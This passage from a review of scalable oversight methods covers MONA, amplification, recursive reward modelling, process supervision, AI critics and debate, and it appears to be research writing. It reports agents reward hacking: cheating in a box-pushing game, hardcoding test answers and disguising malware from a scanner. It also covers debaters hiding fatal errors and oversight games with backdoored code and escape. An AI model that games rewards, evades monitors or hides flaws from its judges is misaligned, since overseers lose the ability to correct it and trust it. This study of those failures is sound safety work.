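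| Asks a better predictor | Consult a panel of grandmasters | The predictor may foresee success without mentioning that it depends on cheating |
| Finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality | Play out the position himself | The agent can nudge him into completing a reward hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Have his pupil play out the position against a chess program | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
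| Waits for the real outcome and gives each step credit for it | Wait for the result of the game | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that having the evaluator predict an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used this method in the two main language-model experiments. This requires less of the evaluator than predicting how he would finish the task himself. He can also take his time. For example, a company could commission a research project to evaluate one action, provided that nobody carries out the action to see what happens. The agent could also explain its reasons, though that gives it another way to mislead him.

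Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on hindsight ratings, which also depend on simulated outcomes and so lose much of the protection that MONA offers. But these ratings address the problem of a single reply sounding better than it is, which MONA does not. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval based on foresight and use other methods to help evaluators spot misleading replies.

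### How much should one step contain?

A step might be one click, one chat reply or a whole day's work. With larger steps, an agent has more freedom to find good strategies, because the evaluator doesn't have to approve of every part. It also has more room to cheat before anyone scores its work.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the evaluator can judge accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. Lindner gave Filan the example of an agent doing research. Developers might let it work for an hour and score whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah has suggested steps of perhaps a hundred small actions such as clicks.

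The safe step size should shrink as agents become more capable. A strongly superhuman agent might do serious damage in a very short step, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be. Better evaluation would allow longer steps, so Lindner imagines combining MONA with AI systems that help people evaluate the agent's actions.

### When is the cost worth paying?

Because MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies such as AlphaGo's move 37, Farquhar and colleagues recommend it mainly for tasks in which measured outcomes don't reliably reflect what people want. Lindner is still optimistic about how much such agents could achieve. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself, and he expects an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is.

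Even so, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought that the stakes were low and that developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward. They made an exception for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money online by sending malicious software. A scanner catches the software. If developers then use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalize whatever the scanner detects, the agent may learn to disguise the software. Under MONA, disguising it would earn no extra approval, because the evaluator wouldn't see how the disguise helped with the task. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

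Reward hacking has since become a wider concern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call tools only to satisfy a requirement and ignore the results, and others that hide their intentions in very long plans. The advice from early 2025 may therefore be out of date, although the survey doesn't show that MONA would work on such agents.

MONA would not prevent all multi-step hacking. An agent might set up a hack by accident and then exploit it once the payoff is within its horizon, much as the myopic agent in the A/B task continues whenever it is in B. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans, but they couldn't prove that it won't happen. The agent in their coding experiment also used single-step hacks, sometimes writing programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty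 for long programs discouraged this.

### Later tests

The main follow-up so far is Nathan Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Using data released by the original team, Heath confirmed that agents under ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of games, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated. Heath did not repeat the full training runs.

His new experiments replaced perfect approval with two simple models, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent trained this way, described in the previous section, never cheated but rarely behaved as intended.

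That agent had trained for only 1,536 moves, or about 30 full-length games, compared with about a million moves in the original experiment. Its average score was −0.363, while an agent that used up all 50 moves without pushing in a box would score −0.5. It therefore seems to have run out of time in most games. The approval models also learned from examples of cheating, which is a further weakness because MONA is meant to work when the evaluator doesn't know about the trick.

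Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a large language model agent doing realistic work. The original team first tried more realistic tasks but had trouble getting any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. In the comments on their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the core team had moved on and that they would like others to continue the work. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that such experiments had become much easier.

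Much of the 2026 research on language-model agents rewards individual steps, but usually in ways that MONA's designers warn against. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, nearly all the step-by-step reward methods it reviews are meant to avoid the need for people to label steps. *TRCA* (2026) describes two common substitutes for these labels, both of which make the reward for a step depend on outcomes. Developers can run the rest of the task many times from a given step and see how often it succeeds, or they can judge the earlier steps after seeing a completed attempt.

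Rewarding individual steps is also not enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends such rewards as a remedy for hacking by agents. But the ordinary agents in the test-writing and loan experiments received the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA agents and still learned to cheat, because their training added up the rewards across steps.

Human approval of each step is also harder to get for some tasks than others. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), which applies step-by-step rewards to long pieces of writing, points out that a passage can be good in many ways, whereas a step in a mathematical argument can often be checked against fairly explicit criteria. Someone who scores an essay passage by passage also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

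## Can judging a long plan be broken into judgements a person can make?

Someone who scores an essay passage by passage may still not know whether it works as a whole, and the same is true of a long plan. Several methods nevertheless split a judgement that is too big for one person into smaller ones, and give many of those to AI systems, to try to raise the limit set by human understanding.

### Consulting the agent about its own work

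Christiano's approval-directed agents depend on the judgement of the person who rates their actions, so he proposed that this person consult the agent before giving a rating. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* explains the idea with an evaluator, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before rating an action that Arthur proposes, Hugh can question another copy of Arthur. Hugh also oversees that copy, again with Arthur's help. He only needs to rate a sample of actions, because a model learns to predict how he would rate the rest.

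Arthur's answers are of little use at first. As they improve, Hugh's ratings improve too, and Arthur learns from the better ratings. The hope is that a person who thinks for long enough with this help can always judge an agent slightly more capable than himself.

Suppose the chess coach can calculate two moves ahead, and his pupil has learned to predict his verdicts. The coach can calculate two moves himself and ask the pupil to judge each position he reaches, so his verdict covers four moves. Once she has learned to predict these better verdicts, repeating the procedure extends his verdict to six moves, and then to eight, which is enough to see that the rook sacrifice wins. Unlike the second round of evaluation in the A/B task, this doesn't require anyone to watch what the agent earns.

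It does require the coach to recognise a won position when he reaches one. If he misjudges the position at the end of the attack, his pupil will have learned the same mistake from him, and further rounds won't correct it.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into an algorithm for training an agent to answer questions. It involves a person, H, an agent, X, and a model, H′, that learns to imitate the person's part of the work. Four processes run in parallel:

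1. H takes a question and asks X a series of subquestions, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers. H then answers the original question.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

In iterated amplification, the model X starts by answering at random, so at first it can learn only what the human H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way by learning to predict the moves its own search selected, but the rules of Go determined who had won. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines answers.

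The researchers tested the algorithm on five computational puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and X has to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. Applying the rule 32 times is the same as applying it 16 times and then another 16, so the question splits into two smaller ones. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples.

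No person took part in these experiments. A hand-written program split the questions, and the simplest ones, such as where the rule sends a single item, always got a correct answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real problems.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method the same year. A person first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided, using a reward model as in RLHF. That agent then helps the person judge another agent's work on a harder task, and the process repeats with harder and harder tasks. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a person might use agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, even if they couldn't write a novel.

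In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, the agent learned to reproduce answers. In recursive reward modelling, the agent learns to produce whatever the assisted person scores highly, so nobody has to be able to write the novel themselves. Leike and colleagues consider their method a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues also expected to use learned rewards in many important applications.

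Leike and colleagues warn that the parts of the evaluation must together cover everything that matters, because the agent might do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

### A business plan in three parts

Suppose an agent proposes a five-year plan for a meal delivery company. The company has 100 freelance couriers and wants to expand by charging £5 per delivery. The evaluator can't judge the whole plan, so he asks each of three sub-judges one question.

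| Sub-judge | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Market | How many deliveries could the company sell in year five at £5 each? | 3 million |
| Cost | How much does a delivery by a freelance courier cost? | £4 |
| Legal | May the company use freelance couriers? | Yes |

All three answers are correct. The evaluator combines them, expects a profit of £3 million in year five, and approves the plan. But suppose the law requires any company with more than 500 couriers to make them employees. If a courier makes 5,000 deliveries a year, 3 million deliveries take 600 couriers. Employing them raises the cost to £6 per delivery, so the company loses £3 million that year.

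The market judge had no reason to think about employment law, the cost judge took freelancers for granted, and the legal judge considered a company with 100 couriers. The evaluator could have found the problem by asking the legal judge about a company with 600. Iterated amplification allows such follow-up questions, but he would only ask this one if he suspected that size mattered. He can't check every combination in a large plan, since 20 parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

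A good plan can also fail this kind of evaluation. Suppose the company delivers below cost so it can sell advertising to restaurants. The cost judge reports a loss on every delivery. Unless someone asks about advertising, the evaluator rejects the plan, much as the coach rejects the rook sacrifice.

### Summarising books from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) split up book summarisation, a task that takes people a long time to judge. Their raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, so the researchers cut each book into about 200 sections. They trained GPT-3 to summarise the sections, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained.

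Raters judged each summary only against its source text, which was either a section of the book or a batch of summaries. Each summary was a separate training episode, and no reward passed between episodes, so the training was myopic, with each summary as one step.

People read 40 popular books from 2020 and scored summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Its book summaries also scored lower than its work on any individual subtask, because errors accumulated from level to level.

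Some errors arose because the model saw too little at once. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for the main character's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues note that a clue in a mystery may seem important only once the reader knows the ending. Love or resentment may also build through details too small to appear in any chapter's summary. As in the business plan, the important information is spread across the parts. The six non-fiction books were all among the 11 with the highest-rated summaries, which suggests that stories are harder to summarise this way, though six books are weak evidence.

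Training at the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first batch of sections and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on whole books. The last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain why, but they found that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

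Current models can read far more text at once than GPT-3 could, so they should make fewer mistakes like the marriage proposal. A rater who hasn't read the book would still have trouble noticing that its summary missed the point.

### Marking each step in mathematics

A solution to a mathematics problem already comes in steps. Process supervision scores each step, while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on primary-school problems. One version of process supervision treated each step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and a reward model trained on people's step labels chose the best.

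Final answers were wrong about equally often under both kinds of supervision. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4 per cent of those from the model trained on final answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.8 per cent for the model trained on step scores and human-written solutions. These figures are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error.

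The people who marked the steps could see a correct solution, so the experiment didn't test whether they could judge a strategy they didn't understand. Uesato and colleagues note that scoring each decision in a chip layout requires detailed knowledge that isn't needed to measure the chip's power consumption.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and 800,000 human labels of individual steps. Its reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so a solution with 20 steps, each 98 per cent likely to be correct, scores about 67 per cent. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the one the reward model scored highest was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the highest-scored solution was correct for 72.9 per cent of questions,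 compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result concerns picking out good solutions rather than learning to produce them.

Since then, many developers have labelled each step by how often repeated attempts from that step succeed, instead of using human labels, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly and hard to collect at scale. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight attempts per step in one of the methods it compares. Because these labels depend on outcomes, they aren't evidence of whether people can judge a solution piece by piece.

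Success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-scoring models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard test sets. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and programming.

### When each person sees only one part

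Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument if each person sees only one step. Experts read film reviews and made true or false claims about them. For each claim, they built an argument from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations to rebut it. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

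| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| Subclaims as well, one step per judge | 69% |

With subclaims, the procedure accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. The researchers had chosen the pass mark after seeing the data, and with other settings accuracy fell as low as 55 per cent. They couldn't say whether adding subclaims had helped. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

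Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations, from a review of the film, called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that the characters were adults, but no short quotation did. Judges also overlooked gaps in arguments whose individual steps seemed reasonable. Ought expected larger arguments with simpler steps to work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

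More recent experiments use AI to split the questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into about nine subtasks each and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. The model then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required searching, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures is based on only a few questions. On the long texts, the model passed 0.5 per cent of subtasks to people, so the gain is weak evidence about human judgement.

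Breaking the task into subtasks did not improve the detection of deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People can answer every subquestion correctly and still miss a problem that no subquestion covers.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the method so that the model had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question. With this help, groups of three raters judged 64.5 per cent of nearly 4,000 items correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent without it. But on items the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. In one set of questions, the model had already answered 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Their accuracy at spotting unsafe plans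 by AI agents also fell, from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the pattern is worrying because an evaluator is most useful when the model is wrong.

Splitting works better when each expert can rule something out independently. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these labels. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the experts rule out the model's answer 10 per cent of the time, the model is wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody has to know the right answer, but this calculation needs a fixed set of options, which a business plan doesn't have.

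### Checklists for long agent tasks

Many recent evaluations of AI agents use a rubric, a list of criteria that a program or language model checks one by one. *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web-browsing tasks, has an average of 6.1 criteria per task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores each of its 46 long computer tasks by a weighted average of its subtask scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes separate criteria for each phase of a long research task. These make it easier to tell which phase went wrong.

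An average score can hide a fatal flaw. If the market, cost and legal questions each count for a third, an illegal business plan can still score 67 per cent. *Odysseys* therefore also reports how often an agent meets every criterion.

Developers also train agents on rubrics. *TRCA* rewards individual actions for finding relevant information or meeting a requirement, and penalizes invalid ones. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes close to recursive reward modelling without a person. When an agent delegates part of a task, it writes weighted criteria for that part, and the same model later scores the result against them. Because the criteria are fixed before the work begins, the work can't influence them. But a rubric also limits what can be rewarded, because a subtask that succeeds in a way no criterion anticipated gets no credit for that.

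### Does good strategy come apart into pieces?

These methods all depend on people being able to recognise a good strategy piece by piece. Christiano and colleagues need only a modest version of this, in which a person coordinating several copies of an agent does better than one copy alone. Even a 10 per cent improvement would give the agent something to learn from. They point out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of an agent would have no office politics. Their example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Learning from results would take about ten years per attempt, but a person could ask separately about costs, risks and how well each design serves different groups.

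Leike and colleagues argue that judging is often easier than doing. Nobody knows a quick method that always finds a round trip visiting every town on a map exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is easy. But this check splits into independent questions, such as whether a road connects each town to the next, whereas the business plan failed because its questions weren't independent.

Organisations also rely on people who have spent years learning how the parts of a business fit together. Such a person may see that a plan will fail but be unable to break that understanding into questions that others could answer separately. Christiano and colleagues accept that considering a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts independently. They note that the trained agent is free to consider the whole problem, but it still learns from answers that people reached by splitting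 the problem.

Even a good split can fail if errors build up. Suppose each answer needs three correct subanswers, and the simplest answers are right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, accuracy falls to 97 per cent one level up, 91 per cent at the next, 76 per cent at the third and 44 per cent at the fourth. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each level, but much less than in this example.

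Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can correct such errors, and suggest using groups of agents. If three agents answer each subquestion independently and the majority decides, accuracy on each subquestion rises from 99 to 99.97 per cent. The answer one level up is then right 99.9 per cent of the time, so accuracy rises with each level instead of falling. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that all three agents share, as with the chess players.

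*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats shared mistakes as a central problem when AI systems help assess whether other AI systems are safe. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it in one case in 100,000. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared false assumption makes them all miss it, they will all miss it in at least one case in 20. An evaluator who treats the tests as independent will be far too confident, even if each test's stated error rate is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues write that recursive reward modelling has no good solution to this problem.

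## Can AI critics, debates and lessons improve a person's judgement?

Recursive reward modelling needs AI systems that make a person a better judge. The simplest is a critic, a language model that reads an answer and describes its flaws. The person still has to decide whether each flaw is real, but that is usually easier than finding it. For example, a chess coach may overlook the best defence to an attack but can see that it works once someone shows it to him.

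### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. People wrote critiques of the model's own summaries, and the model learned to imitate those critiques. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50 per cent more flaws and took little extra time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found more of the serious ones.

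Some of these extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without it, so even with help they missed more than half.

Training a critic is hard when nobody knows what it should have found. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) addressed this by paying contractors to insert bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. They then ranked several critiques of the program, which was easier because they knew about the inserted bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques.

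CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they lowered its rating substantially. When people rated such answers a second time without critiques, they marked down only 6 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the difference doesn't measure only how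 much a critique improves someone's judgement.

Neither study involved long-range strategy. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. The flaw in the delivery company's plan was similar to such a bug, because it lay in how the answers fitted together. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether feedback from assisted raters trains a better model.

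A critic may also leave out flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues' model could both describe flaws in an answer and score how likely the answer was to contain one. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap between written critiques and scores narrowed in larger models, so a model might rate an answer as probably flawed without giving any explanation that a person could check.

Critics mostly help with answers that look better than they are. Saunders and colleagues' raters gave a model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 with the model's help, down from 5.6 without it. But the rook sacrifice looks worse to the chess coach than it is. He can already see that it loses a rook, and he needs someone to answer that objection.

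### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, in which one system can raise an objection and another can answer it. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. For a task with many actions, the agents hold a separate debate about each action.

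The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose an agent claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the agent must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and they divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

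Irving and colleagues prove that if two agents debate perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in games of limited length.

Their example of a debate about strategy comes from Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is good. But another copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, and the two can play to the end, when the novice counts the score. Similarly, one agent could defend the rook sacrifice by playing out the attack against the best defence another agent can find. The coach would only have to recognise checkmate. If each side has 30 possible moves at every turn, an eight-move attack has about 4 × 10²³ possible continuations,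 but he needs to watch only one if both agents play well.

Debates about most strategies can't be settled this way. The rules of chess determine what follows from each move, but two agents debating a business plan can only predict what customers, competitors and courts will do, so the judge still has to decide whose predictions are more plausible. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats games like chess as debates about the best strategy, but acknowledges that few problems take this form.

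### Experiments with human and AI judges

The strongest results for debate come from questions about stories that the judge hasn't read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a whole science-fiction story and had them argue for two different answers to a question about it. The models could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. The judge chose between the two answers. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

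| Help the judge received | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, which supports the claim that debate favours the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's accuracy in earlier experiments.

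These judges lacked only information, which is the easier gap to close. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A debate about next year's market has no comparable source to quote.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with AI models as judges. Debate again helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When both had the same information, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than alone. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout, but Kenton and colleagues say the adviser is easy to beat because it is wrong half the time.

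They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in training. Judges with a single adviser were equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong. Judges who saw a debate were much better at noticing a wrong answer, although they also rejected more right ones. Training a single adviser to convince judges would therefore reinforce its wrong answers along with its right ones, and debate would reinforce fewer wrong answers.

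*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half started with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

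Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, still only about 8 points better than chance, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. They note that their task involved no long-range problem-solving and that no outside experts had checked the statements.

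AI judges had mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. If developers replace human judges with such panels, the panels may entrench a shared mistake.

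Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debates help a weak judge label a stronger model's answers only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies. One found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. For open-ended work by AI agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to know whether debate works better than recursive reward modelling or scoring each step.

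### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater may be able to win by hiding an error rather than telling a convincing lie. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

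Suppose an agent defends a bad five-year plan with 100 claims, all of which must be true for the plan to work. One is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest opponent is sure the plan is bad, but if it has to attack one claim, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one. A good plan with 100 true claims would survive the same attack, so the judge can't tell the bad plan from the good one. The prime-number debate avoids this problem because the opponent can always work out which half contains the error.

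One way to prevent hidden errors is to make the debater write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to check every part. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose another set of rules:

1. One agent, the prover, splits its argument into claims.
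2. The other agent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 per cent without knowing which one is false. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't offer a better estimate for any of them. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is too low for the judge to accept the plan.

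Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover and needs only comparable computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it finds a stable argument, meaning one that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't overturn. An argument that depends on every one of 100 true claims isn't stable. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99 per cent, just one point too low, the probability for the plan as a whole drops to 37 per cent.

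A prover can sometimes find a stronger argument that doesn't depend on any single piece of evidence. Someone defending a long computer program, for example, can supply many overlapping tests. But if a plan works only when each of its many steps succeeds, there may be no such argument, and the judge will reject the plan even if it is good. These rules therefore protect the judge from hidden errors, but they also lead him to reject some good strategies that he doesn't understand.

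The result is theoretical, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops another set of rules and counts the prover-estimator version as progress on the problem.

### When the AI system is much stronger than its judge

Help that works against a slightly stronger system may fail against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with language models of different abilities in four games. In each game, an overseer tried to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping its control. They described the models' abilities with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the chance that the overseer wins is

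P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the other player's lead in rating points at that particular game. A lead of 400 points leaves the overseer with a 9 per cent chance.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage. Direct supervision then succeeds half the time. Adding one intermediate model raises this to about 58 per cent because each gap is smaller, but with three the rate falls to about 52 per cent because more steps can fail.

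With the best number of links, they estimated these success rates for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
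| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate, at about half, but a judge guessing between two answers would do as well. The rates fall further for stronger systems. On the factual questions used for the main debate result, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were right more often, which is encouraging if the judge can improve too. Mafia and the wargame involve strategy over several rounds, but they are invented scenarios, so they don't show whether an overseer could judge a real plan.

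### Chess players with advisers they can't trust

An informal experiment called deception chess comes closer to the problem of judging strategy. A weak player chooses moves with advice from three stronger players, one of whom wants him to win while the other two secretly want him to lose. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex faced the chess program Komodo 12 and Zane was the honest adviser. The participants' ratings ranged very roughly from 800 to 1600. A player rated 700 points above an opponent is expected to score about 98 per cent, so the advisers could have seen much that Alex couldn't.

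As the player in deception chess, Alex had to choose moves before anyone knew how the game would end, like an evaluator who scores an action as it happens. The novice in Irving and colleagues' Go example only has to count the score at the end. In deception chess, a dishonest adviser can give a bad move a simple justification, while the best move may depend on tactics that the player can't follow. The player might even prefer the worse adviser because that adviser's suggestions resemble his own ideas.

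A single game can't show how often a weak player picks the right advice. A larger experiment could ask players to choose a move before and after hearing the advisers, in positions where strong programs agree on the best one. The most useful measure would be how often players accept good moves they had first rejected, because unaided approval would fail to reinforce those moves. Researchers would also have to count how often the advisers talk players out of good moves.

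### Learning strategy from a stronger player

Critics and debaters help with one decision at a time, whereas a lesson could improve an evaluator's judgement in many later decisions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They developed a method for extracting concepts from the program and finding chess positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters took part and improved at solving these positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

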